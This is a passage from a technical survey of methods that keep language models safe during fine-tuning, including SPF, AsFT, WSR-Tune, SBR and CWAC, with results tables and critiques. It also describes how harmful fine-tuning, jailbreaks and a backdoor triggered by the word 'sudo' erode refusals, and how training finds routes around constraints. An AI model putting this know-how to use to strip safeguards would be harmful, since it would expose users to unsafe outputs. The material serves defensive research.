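They also found that the harmful direction was almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They take this as evidence that harmful updates lie in the space that AsFT penalises. But nearly all directions are almost at right angles to each other in a space with so many dimensions. Two random directions in a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.0002, which is smaller than either figure. The useful changes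 for learning mathematics probably lie mostly in the penalised space too.

The penalty assumes that every direction outside the alignment direction is dangerous, but the basin experiment shows only that one particular direction is dangerous and another is fairly safe.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10 per cent of them harmful. The harmful score comes from a moderation model, as in the study of Lisa.

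| Method | News: harmful score | News: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful score | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.6 | 84.3 | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Lisa | 16.8 | 81.8 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 5.6 | 81.2 | 36.0 | 23.6 |
| AsFT | 4.0 | 84.3 | 14.4 | 26.0 |

AsFT was safer than Safe LoRA on both tasks and more accurate. It also lowered the harmful score of three other models on the news task, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 15.2, down from 73.6. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 worked well, while stronger penalties reduced accuracy.

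In another test, Yang and colleagues reversed the penalty, penalising changes along the alignment direction and leaving the rest free. Harmful scores stayed high at every penalty strength. They conclude that the choice of direction matters, but there is a simpler explanation. If the alignment difference in each layer is treated as one long list of numbers, as it seems to be in their cosine measurements, the alignment direction is one among millions. AsFT would then penalise almost every possible change and act much like the weight-distance penalty. The reverse penalty would restrict almost nothing, which would explain why it offered little protection. If the formula instead applies to whole matrices, it has the same problem as in Safe LoRA, because $C_\perp$ would be zero for a square matrix of full rank and there would be no penalty.

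A variant of AsFT is for models without a published base version. It first fine-tunes on harmful data to find harmful directions, then steers the real training away from them. Across five dataset sizes, its average harmful score was 9.0, compared with 14.8 for plain fine-tuning and 3.2 for standard AsFT, while accuracy was about 84 per cent for all three. In this partial comparison, restricting a few harmful directions helped, but less than restricting nearly all directions.

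### SPF: evidence that safety uses few directions

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) takes the opposite approach to AsFT, letting the model change in most directions and blocking only a few. Zhang and colleagues published it in January 2026, with measurements meant to show that blocking a few directions is enough to keep the model safe.

The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own direction and a *singular value* $\sigma_i$ that gives its strength. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of a gradient's energy, meaning the sum of its squared singular values, the strongest $k$ patterns contain:

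$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$$

where $r$ is the total number of patterns. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as follows.

| Directions kept | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Ten directions held 85 per cent of the energy of the safety gradient, but less than half of the energy of the gradients for mathematics or code. The safety figure was slightly higher for Mistral (88 per cent) and Qwen (90 per cent).

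Part of this difference may come from the length and variety of the examples, not from anything special about safety. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, so a short text can produce only a few directions. Refusals are short and resemble one another, while worked mathematics solutions are longer and more varied. Measuring the gradient on harmless answers that are also short and similar to one another would help separate the two explanations.

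Even if the low rank has a mundane cause, it makes the safety gradient cheap to estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared the main directions from a single safety example with those from a whole batch, using the score

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U_{\text{single}}^\top U_{\text{batch}} \rVert_F^2}{\min(\text{rank}(U_{\text{single}}),\ \text{rank}(U_{\text{batch}}))}$$

where the columns of each $U$ are the main directions. A score of 0 means that the two sets are at right angles, and 1 means that the smaller set lies entirely within the larger. The score was consistently above 0.8 across the layers of the Llama model. One example therefore gives directions that mostly belong to the batch's set, although a high score does not guarantee that it finds all of them.

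### How SPF corrects each step

SPF uses one fixed safety example throughout training. The prompt is a question about how to bypass safety checks, and the answer is a short refusal. Each training step works as follows.

1. Compute the task gradient on a batch of task examples.
2. Compute the safety gradient on the single safety example, using the model's current weights.
3. Take the inner product of the two. If it is zero or positive, use the task gradient unchanged.
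4. If it is negative, use SVD to find the $k$ strongest directions in the safety gradient for each weight matrix. These are the columns of $U_k$.
5. Remove everything along those directions from the task gradient, then update the weights.

The correction in the last step is

$$G = G_u - U_k U_k^\top G_u$$

where $G_u$ is the task gradient in matrix form. For a matrix with a single column, this is the same calculation that turned (3, 1) into (2.8, 1.4). With $k = 10$ and a matrix of 4,096 rows, it blocks about 0.24 per cent of the possible changes.

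The matrix version is less precise than the example with two weights. It removes every change along the chosen directions, including any that would have strengthened refusals. It doesn't remove changes along the weaker safety directions, which hold about 15 per cent of the Llama safety gradient's energy at $k = 10$, so the corrected step can still conflict slightly with safety. Even a step without this conflict could raise the safety loss through curvature, because a gradient describes the slope only at the current weights.

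Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, blocking $k$ of $r$ directions slows learning by a factor of at most $r/(r-k)$. Blocking 10 of 4,096 directions gives a factor of only 1.002. But the proof assumes that the safety directions are random with respect to the task gradient, and their measurements show that the two often conflict. The practical results are better evidence that SPF does little harm to task performance.

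SPF uses one fixed safety example to constrain the direction of change, so it is both a fixed-example method and a constraint method. The safety gradient changes as the weights change, but the prompt and refusal used to compute it stay the same for every task. One example may not be enough for every kind of task.

### How well SPF works

The table shows the ASR after five epochs of plain fine-tuning and of SPF.

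| Model | Before | Harmful pairs: plain | Harmful pairs: SPF | Mathematics: plain | Mathematics: SPF | Code: plain | Code: SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.015 | 0.955 | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.285 | 0.000 |
| Mistral | 0.236 | 0.985 | 0.240 | 0.294 | 0.018 | 0.345 | 0.042 |
| Qwen | 0.121 | 0.988 | 0.124 | 0.145 | 0.003 | 0.270 | 0.015 |

With SPF, all three models kept almost exactly their original level of safety when fine-tuned on harmful data. SPF also reduced task performance only slightly. The Llama model's accuracy in mathematics was 0.847, compared with 0.849 after plain fine-tuning, and its code score was 0.980, compared with 0.983.

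When Zhang and colleagues trained the Llama model on a mix of mathematics data and harmful pairs, its attack success rate (ASR) was zero with SPF and 0.974 without it. The best of the four mixing methods, DeepAlign, reached 0.015 but needed 256 safety examples. SPF increased the computing time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU-hours, while DeepAlign took 1.98.

SPF also protected the code-trained Llama model against disguised requests. It cut the ASR under AutoDAN from 0.615 to 0.005. Under DRA, an attack that hides a harmful request and has the model reconstruct it, the ASR fell from 1.000 to 0.176, well below the 0.735 measured before any fine-tuning.

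Blocking harmful changes cannot by itself explain why models became safer than they were before fine-tuning. Mistral's ASR fell from 0.236 to 0.018 after mathematics training with SPF. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gains to the steps on which the task and safety gradients agree. SPF keeps those steps, so the task data can strengthen refusals while the corrections stop other steps from weakening them.

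This is plausible for mathematics and code, where the agreement between the gradients went up and down during training. It is less convincing for harmful data, where the gradients were strongly opposed. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that ASR approached zero with longer training on every dataset, including the harmful one. Another possibility is that SPF makes models more likely to refuse in general. Their measures of harmfulness, task performance and general knowledge might not reveal this, because none of them tests whether the model refuses harmless prompts that look harmful.

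In the experiment with mathematics and harmful pairs, blocking 10 directions was enough to bring the ASR close to zero. Blocking 100 or 1,000 noticeably reduced accuracy in mathematics and made training much slower. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocking 10 to 20.

### Changing the coordinates before freezing anything

Blocking a direction is different from freezing individual weights, because a direction can involve many weights at once. Suppose a refusal depends on the sum of two weights. Freezing one does not protect the refusal, since the other can still change the sum, and freezing both leaves neither to train. A developer could instead block changes to the sum, so that both weights could still change, but only by equal and opposite amounts.

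*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to whole models. (These are not the Kim and colleagues who studied training settings.) The method, WSR-Tune, has four steps.

1. Run a set of harmful prompts and safe refusals through the aligned model and record the internal states that enter each layer.
2. Use SVD to find the main patterns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in those states, and rewrite the layer's weights in terms of them as $\widetilde{W} = WU$, where the columns of $U$ are the patterns.
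3. Measure how strongly the safety loss depends on each number in $\widetilde{W}$, and freeze the top 10 per cent.
4. Fine-tune the remaining numbers on the task.

Rewriting the weights does not change what the model does. Freezing the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of $\widetilde{W}$ means that

$$(\text{row } i \text{ of } \Delta W)\cdot u_j = 0$$

so one particular output of the layer must keep responding in the same way to one particular pattern. The original weights can still change as long as this remains true. In the Llama-2 model, 98.2 per cent of them were partly restricted but still able to move.

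SPF finds new directions during training from the gradient of one example, and it acts only on steps that conflict with safety. WSR-Tune chooses its directions once, from the internal states that a whole safety set produces, and blocks the selected changes at every step. It therefore also blocks changes to the frozen numbers that would have strengthened refusals, but it doesn't need to detect each conflict as it arises. WSR-Tune strictly limits changes to a small part of the model, whereas AsFT penalizes changes to most of it.

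### Does the change of coordinates help?

Kim, Won and colleagues compared several methods by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, without harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) below is an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it did not begin with a known refusal phrase.

| Training | ASR (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
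|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Full, with important original weights frozen | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Full, with WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 |
| LoRA | 25.9 | 36.2 |
| LoRA, with Safe LoRA | 8.3 | 31.1 |
| LoRA, with AsFT | 5.3 | 19.7 |
| LoRA, with a version of WSR-Tune | 7.4 | 33.5 |

Freezing important weights in the original coordinates prevented most of the unsafe answers. Changing the coordinates lowered the ASR by only another 2.3 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. The gap was much larger in a different test with a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model. Freezing 10 per cent of the original weights left an ASR of 34.0 per cent, and freezing half left 18.4 per cent. WSR-Tune reached 14.7 per cent while freezing only 10 per cent.

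It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from freezing. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, WSR-Tune had an ASR of 6.8 per cent when it froze 1 per cent of the numbers and 6.9 per cent when it froze 10 per cent. The most important numbers may all be in that first 1 per cent. But the change of coordinates may also affect training by itself, because common optimisers adjust the step size separately for each number. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would measure that effect.

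The new coordinates separate safety from the task only partly. Kim, Won and colleagues found that the frozen numbers covered 53 per cent of the layers' internal activity from safety examples and 36 per cent of that from mathematics examples, compared with 32 and 29 per cent in the original coordinates. They also cite work that found substantial overlap between the directions used for safety and those used for other abilities. If the overlap is large, any method that blocks the safety directions must either reduce task performance or leave some safety unprotected.

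AsFT shows that blocking too much change can reduce accuracy. It was the safest of the LoRA methods in the comparison, but its accuracy in mathematics was little more than half that of plain LoRA. Yang and colleagues had found that AsFT improved accuracy on the same kind of problem, but they trained on only 1,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.00005. Kim, Won and colleagues used the full training set and a learning rate six times as high. Plain fine-tuning can move the weights much further under those conditions, so a penalty on most of that movement would limit learning more.

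The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On news classification, AsFT lowered the ASR from 7.5 to 4.1 per cent and accuracy only from 92.8 to 91.5 per cent. The LoRA version of WSR-Tune had slightly higher accuracy than plain LoRA on that task, at 93.3 per cent, but was no safer, with an ASR of 8.0 per cent. Kim, Won and colleagues did not include SPF in their comparison or test WSR-Tune on task data containing harmful examples, where SPF's results were strongest.

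## Why can a model obey a constraint and still become unsafe?

A constraint limits something a developer can measure, such as how far the weights have moved or whether they have moved in certain directions. These quantities don't directly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it can stay within the limit and still stop refusing them. Researchers offer four main explanations: the model may be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways, the constraint may cover only part of the computation, small errors may build up over many steps, or safety may depend on the same directions as useful abilities.

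### Redundancy: other routes to the same behaviour

A language model has billions of weights, and many different settings of them produce nearly the same answers. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that this redundancy defeats most defences. A constraint may rule out some of the unsafe settings, but training on harmful data can still reach others.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between its weights and those of the aligned model. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance hardly changed, going from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. This can happen because the weights can keep changing while staying the same distance from where they started. For example, if a model has two weights and starts at (0, 0), the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are equally far from the start, and training can move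 the weights from one to the other along a circle.

A penalty on changes to the model's internal states did no better. Between steps 120 and 480, the states stayed at a distance of about 35 from the original ones, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

Both penalties could have been stronger, and a tight enough limit would keep any model close to its original behaviour. But when Lu and colleagues trained the model on harmless film reviews with no penalty, its weights moved by more than 2. A limit that allowed this much movement would also have allowed the harmful training, which required less than half as much.

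Lu and colleagues also tested whether blocking a few harmful directions could work. They restricted each weight update to the form

$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top$$

where $a$ is a random list of numbers that stays fixed and $b$ is a list that training can adjust. They tried eight random choices of $a$, and every run produced a harmful score above 65. The eight updates were almost at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, so a defence that blocks a few of them will leave many others open.

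The experiment doesn't fully establish this conclusion. The cosine similarity of two such updates is the similarity of their $a$ lists multiplied by the similarity of their $b$ lists. Random $a$ lists of this length are almost always nearly at right angles, so the updates would have had a similarity close to zero even if training had found the same $b$ every time. SPF recomputes a few safety directions at each step and blocks directions on the $b$ side, so it could in principle have blocked all eight attacks.

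### Anchoring the model's final state

Lu and colleagues propose constraining the model where it has fewer alternatives. Just before a language model outputs a token, it computes a final internal state $h$. It gives each possible token $t$ the score $h^\top w_t$, where $w_t$ is a list of numbers for that token. If these lists stay frozen and $h$ does not change, the probabilities for the next token cannot change, even if the earlier layers do.

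Their method, safety bottleneck regularisation (SBR), first runs a few harmful prompts, called anchors, through the aligned model and saves the final state at the end of each prompt. During fine-tuning it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is one of $K$ anchors, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is its saved state and $h_\theta$ is its current state. The anchors need no written answers.

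The main tests used eight anchors and 20 epochs of training on data with 10 per cent harmful examples. The results are averages over film reviews, news sorting, school mathematics and general instructions.

| Method | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | 25.1 | 76.0 |
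| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 |

Vaccine and Booster are meant to harden a model before fine-tuning begins. DeepAlign here means the method that limits how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer.

A single anchor lowered the harmful score on the film-review task from 67.8 to about 6. In runs of 50 epochs, the rival defences' harmful scores rose above 30 within the first ten epochs, while SBR remained effective throughout. When 30 per cent of the data was harmful, SBR's score stayed low, at 7.3 for Llama, 6.2 for Qwen2.5 and 10.3 for Gemma.

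Lu and colleagues also tried an attack with a hidden trigger. The training data taught the model to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with the word "sudo". After plain fine-tuning, the harmful score was 3.2 without the trigger and 65.7 with it. With SBR, the score on requests containing the trigger fell to 4.7.

The best evidence for redundancy comes from moving the penalty to other layers. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 of 32 and 55.9 at layer 30, and it fell to 5.8 only at the final layer. The two layers after layer 30 were apparently enough to turn a nearly unchanged internal state into a harmful answer. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning mainly disrupts the late stages of the computation.

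Lu and colleagues explain the success of a single anchor by measuring distances in the final state. Other harmful prompts were closer to the anchor than harmless ones, with average distances of 2.5 and 6.8. But the harmless prompts were film reviews, which are very different from requests for help with a crime. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones may be much closer to the anchor, and the study did not measure false refusals.

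SBR also fixes only the state from which the model chooses its first word. It does not directly prevent the model from continuing a harmful answer that someone else has started. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR does not address jailbreaks at inference time. They did not compare it with SPF or any other method that keeps updating the directions it blocks.

### Constraining weights or activations alone

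Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, make a related argument about individual layers. A layer multiplies its incoming activations $h$, the numbers that make up the model's internal state, by its weights $W$ and then applies a simple function $f$. After fine-tuning, its output has changed by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\right)$$

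where the zeros mark original values and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A constraint on the weights makes $\Delta W$ small but leaves the part with $\Delta h$. A constraint on the activations makes $\Delta h$ small but leaves the part with $\Delta W$.

The activations that reach a layer depend only on the text and the weights of earlier layers, so if no weight could change, the activations for a given prompt could not change either. But fine-tuning can bypass a weight constraint that covers only some layers or allows small changes that add up from one layer to the next. Most practical constraints do at least one of these.

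Constraining activations has a different weakness. The constraint covers only the prompts on which the developer measures activations. Suppose a safety prompt produces the activations (1, 0) and a new harmful prompt produces (0.8, 0.6). Adding (0, 1) to a row of weights leaves the output for the safety prompt unchanged but raises the output for the new prompt by 0.6. SBR has the same weakness in principle, and relies on other harmful prompts being close to its anchors.

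Peng and colleagues propose constraining both, in a method called CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints).

1. **Weights.** They run harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the activations that enter one weight matrix in selected layers. During fine-tuning, they allow only updates that hardly affect the matrix's output for those activations.
2. **Activations.** They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They choose 100 features linked to refusals and penalise changes to them on harmful prompts.

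The autoencoder took about 6.5 hours to train on one GPU, but it needs training only once for each model. After that, CWAC slowed fine-tuning by less than 10 per cent.

The ablation compares each constraint with the combination. The figures are harmful scores averaged over film reviews, news sorting and school mathematics. These averages were recalculated from the individual task scores because two of the averages printed in the paper do not match those scores.

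| Model | Plain | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Combining the weight and activation constraints was safest on three of the four models, but the weight constraint alone provided most of the protection. Adding the activation constraint made Mistral less safe. These results suggest that two constraints often work better than one, but they don't show that a defence needs both.

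Adding the activation constraint to the weight constraint raised accuracy in mathematics by 7 to 10 percentage points on every model. This is also hard to explain, because an extra restriction would not normally make a task easier to learn. The runs may have differed in some other way too.

Closing both routes reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. When half of the film-review data was harmful, the CWAC model's harmful score was 30.8, compared with 82.0 after plain fine-tuning.

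### Curvature: safe steps that add up to damage

Projection relies on the slope of the safety loss at the current weights, but that slope changes as the weights move. *Curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes, makes even a corrected step slightly unsafe.

In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the safety gradient was (−1, 2) and projection turned the task gradient (3, 1) into (2.8, 1.4). Suppose the safety loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. A change $d$ in the weights then changes the safety loss by

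$$g_s\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2$$

For a corrected step of size 0.1, the first part is zero and the second is ½ × 0.1² × (2.8² + 1.4²), or 0.049. The uncorrected step would have raised the safety loss by 0.15, so projection prevents about two thirds of that increase.

The effect of later steps depends on whether the method updates its projection. After the first step, the safety gradient has changed to (−1.28, 1.86) and is no longer at right angles to (2.8, 1.4). A second step in the same direction raises the safety loss by 0.147, three times as much as the first. Ten steps in that direction, including the first, raise it by 4.9 in total.

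If the method recalculates the projection before every step, each step again raises the safety loss by only about 0.049, provided that the corrected gradient does not grow. Ten steps then raise it by at most about 0.49, and taking 20 steps of half the size would halve that increase. With a fixed direction, the smaller steps would lead to the same point and still raise the safety loss by 4.9.

SPF recalculates its projection, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the safety loss can drift over $T$ steps:

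$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_T)-\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_0)\right] \le C_s\,\eta\left(\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_T)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}C_sC_u\,\eta^3\,T\sigma^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_u$ are the safety and task losses, $C_s$ and $C_u$ are their maximum curvatures, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ measures the random variation between batches. The first part depends on how much the task loss has fallen. If $C_s$ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the task loss falls by 2, this part allows the safety loss to rise by 0.2. The second part grows with every step, even after the model stops improving at the task.

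The proof seems to leave out another effect of the variation between batches, which would add $\tfrac{1}{2}C_s\eta^2T\sigma^2$. At the learning rates the theorem allows, this term is at least as large as the noise term the proof does include. A small enough learning rate would still keep the total low, but very long training would be less safe than the published bound implies.

The proof also assumes that the projection removes the whole safety gradient and that training uses ordinary gradient descent. SPF removes only the strongest safety directions, and the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On the first step, AdamW would turn the corrected gradient (2.8, 1.4) into roughly (1, 1), which is no longer at right angles to the safety gradient. This change helps safety here, but the same change to the opposite gradient, (−2.8, −1.4), would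 harm it. The bound therefore explains why SPF might work but does not guarantee that it will.

Methods that choose their directions before training and never update them, such as AsFT and CWAC's weight constraint, could be more exposed to this problem. CWAC's constraint keeps a matrix's response to the recorded activations nearly constant, however far the weights move. But the model's activations change as other layers learn, so the recorded ones gradually go out of date. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001, CWAC's harmful score rose from 35 to 68 and AsFT's from 47 to 82. Plain fine-tuning's score also rose, from 53 to 80, so curvature is only one possible cause.

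### When the training path bends

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) develops a fuller theory of how curvature weakens safety. The example above assumes equal curvature in every direction, but the paper assumes that safety is sensitive to movement in only a few directions. Training on harmless data at first moves the model almost at right angles to these directions. The task gradient then changes as the model learns, and the model's path bends towards them.

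If training proceeds smoothly for a time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

where $g$ is the task gradient at the start and $(\nabla g)\,g$ describes how it changes along the path. The first part avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not. If $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends towards them, weighted by how sensitive they are, the movement into them is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$. The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it rises by about $\tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2t^4$. With $\gamma = 1$, the rise is 0.125 at time 1 and 2 at time 2. Doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large.

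This could explain why a model sometimes seems stable for a while and then quickly becomes unsafe. But the proof has an error term that shrinks only in proportion to $t^3$, so early in training it could be larger than the predicted damage. The region of safe weights might also curve. If it bends the same way as the training path, the model could follow it and lose less safety than the theory predicts.

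The experiments support parts of the theory but do not test the $t^4$ law. Springer and colleagues measured sensitivity on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. The small sample may partly explain this pattern, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 independent directions.

Springer and colleagues also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score was high for models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or openly harmful data, and much lower for most of the ordinary harmless datasets. However, it did not clearly pick out a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA may need a measure that includes curvature, which required more computation than they could manage.

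Their claim that fine-tuning inevitably weakens safety is too strong for their results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of a three-billion-parameter Llama model was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either conversation summaries or 100 mathematics problems. Training on the same mathematics problems raised a smaller Qwen model's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.63.

Springer and colleagues recommend estimating $\gamma$ before training, monitoring movement in the sensitive directions during training, and developing defences that update those directions as the model changes. Guo and colleagues' measurements support updating the directions. They found that safety training made the safety loss less sharply curved, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrated sharp curvature in some of the model's late layers. A defence that identifies the sensitive directions only before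 fine-tuning could therefore miss the ones that matter later.

### Overlap: are safety directions separate from useful ones?

Blocking safety directions works well only if the model can learn the task without them. Peng and colleagues cite *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2025) to support the view that a model's safety-related representations are not linearly distinct and may reorganise during fine-tuning. If so, no fixed set of directions would isolate safety from everything else the model represents.

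This is consistent with the evidence that safety gradients have most of their strength in a few directions, because task gradients can also lie in those directions. In the two-weight example, the safety gradient (−1, 2) spans the same one-dimensional subspace whatever the task gradient is. If the task gradient were (2, −4), it would lie along the same line, and projection would leave (0, 0). The model would stay safe but learn nothing. If the task gradient were (2, 1), projection would remove nothing.

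Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights caused its safety to collapse, while removing a random 3 per cent had little effect. This shows that some weights matter much more to safety than others, though those weights may also affect the model's other abilities.

The results for WSR-Tune and SPF suggest that the parts of a model used for safety and for mathematics partly overlap. The weights that WSR-Tune froze to protect safety also covered some of the internal activity from mathematics, but SPF noticeably reduced accuracy in mathematics only when it blocked far more than ten directions. The strongest safety directions may be mostly separate from what mathematics requires, while the weaker ones may overlap with it more.

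Mathematics is also a fairly easy test, because a model can learn it without changing how it responds to dangerous subjects. Medical advice or computer security would be harder tests, since useful answers there can resemble answers that safety training discourages. To test separability convincingly, researchers would need to block the same directions on many such tasks and measure refusals, false refusals and task performance together.

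Peng and colleagues' own method depends on some separation, since it selects features linked to refusals and tries to leave the rest free to change. This may still be consistent, because a sparse autoencoder might distinguish features that share the same small subspace. But if the selected features also helped with the task, holding them steady would limit learning just as projection does.

### Which explanations can hold together?

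The redundancy and curvature explanations can both be true. There may be many unsafe settings of the weights, and curvature may help a model reach one of them despite a constraint that looked safe at the start. The argument about weights and activations is largely a special case of redundancy, in which the unconstrained part of the model compensates for the constrained part.

SPF's results conflict with Lu and colleagues' claim that blocking specific directions cannot work. Suppose a method measured the safety loss perfectly and recalculated its projection before each of many tiny steps. Every step would be at right angles to the current safety gradient, so the safety loss would hardly change. Training could not reach an unsafe setting without raising that loss, no matter how many unsafe settings existed.

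Redundancy can still defeat practical versions of this method, which measure safety on only a few prompts. SPF uses one prompt, so a model could keep refusing it while learning to answer others. SPF's low attack success rates suggest that this did not happen much in its tests, but the tests on purely harmful data were fairly short. They ran for 20 epochs on 100 examples, or about 40 training steps, compared with 600 in Lu and colleagues' stress tests. Running SPF through the same 600 steps would test the disagreement more directly.

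Springer and colleagues' theory also doesn't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' measurements. The theory assumes that the task gradient starts almost at right angles to the safety directions, but Zhang and colleagues found that the task and safety gradients conflicted during most steps, even on mathematics and code. If the gradients conflict from the start, ordinary overlap can explain the damage without curvature bending the path. Curvature may matter more for a protected model, in which projection has already removed the direct conflict.

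Overlap is compatible with all the other explanations, but where it exists, no method can guarantee complete safety without hurting performance on some task. SBR anchors the final state, so it doesn't have to choose which weights to protect, but it still faces this problem. For example, a company training a model to answer legitimate questions about computer security may need it to respond differently to prompts very close to an anchor about hacking.

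## How is task data filtered to protect safety?

To filter task data, a developer removes the examples that seem most likely to weaken refusals, or gives them less weight, and then fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. Filters differ mainly in how they identify risky examples.

### Moderation models

The simplest filter is a moderation model, a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless. A company that sells fine-tuning can run one over every uploaded example and delete whatever it flags. Well-known moderation models include Meta's Llama Guard and the one behind OpenAI's Moderation API. As Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, point out, these tools look for clearly harmful content and not for harmless examples that happen to weaken safety. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who froze safety layers.)

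Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested an even simpler filter. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, with 10 to 30 per cent of them labelled harmful. To filter the data, they prompted a language model to judge whether each pair would be harmful to use for fine-tuning, and removed the pair if the answer was yes. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the filter did not lower the fine-tuned model's harmful score, which was 40.6 with the filter and 39.9 without it. For another model, Vicuna, the same prompt removed most of the dataset.

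Choi and colleagues also estimated the effect of a perfect filter by removing every pair labelled harmful. When 30 per cent of the data was harmful, this lowered the harmful score, the percentage of the model's answers that were harmful, from 40.9 to 32.0. Some of the labels may have been wrong, since Fang and colleagues found the supposedly safe answers in BeaverTails noisy. But correctly labelled harmless data can also weaken refusals.

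### Scores from the model's internal states

Choi and colleagues' own method, SAFT, looks for harmful examples in the model's internal states. It records one state for each example, subtracts the average over the dataset, and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the states vary. The score of example $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle z_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

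where $z_i$ is its centred state and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions. SAFT deletes every example whose score exceeds a threshold. The researchers used 100 labelled examples to choose $k$ and the threshold.

The table shows the Llama model's harmful score after each kind of filtering. Random removal deleted the same number of examples as SAFT.

| Harmful share of data | No filter | Asking a language model | Random removal | SAFT |
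|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.2 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 39.4 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 29.1 |
| 30% | 40.9 | 40.5 | 37.5 | 29.6 |

SAFT lowered the score by 8 to 11 points, compared with 2 to 3 for random removal, and hardly changed the model's helpfulness on harmless questions. But the method assumes that harmful examples differ from the average more than harmless ones do. This is plausible for BeaverTails, where every example is a short exchange and harmfulness may be the most obvious difference between them. In a dataset of mathematics and poetry, the strongest direction would probably separate the two subjects, and a high score along it would be weak evidence of harm.

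LARF, the method that Li and colleagues propose, compares each example with known safe and unsafe answers instead. It has two stages.

1. **Find a sensitive layer.** As in the study of safety layers, the researchers change the strength of each layer's weights and count false refusals. They choose the layer where this count changes most, which was layer 13 in two Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.
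2. **Score the examples.** They take a set of harmful prompts, pair each with a refusal and with a harmful answer, and average the layer's states for each kind of pair. The score of a task example with state $r_i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \cos(r_i, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_i, r_{\text{safe}})$$

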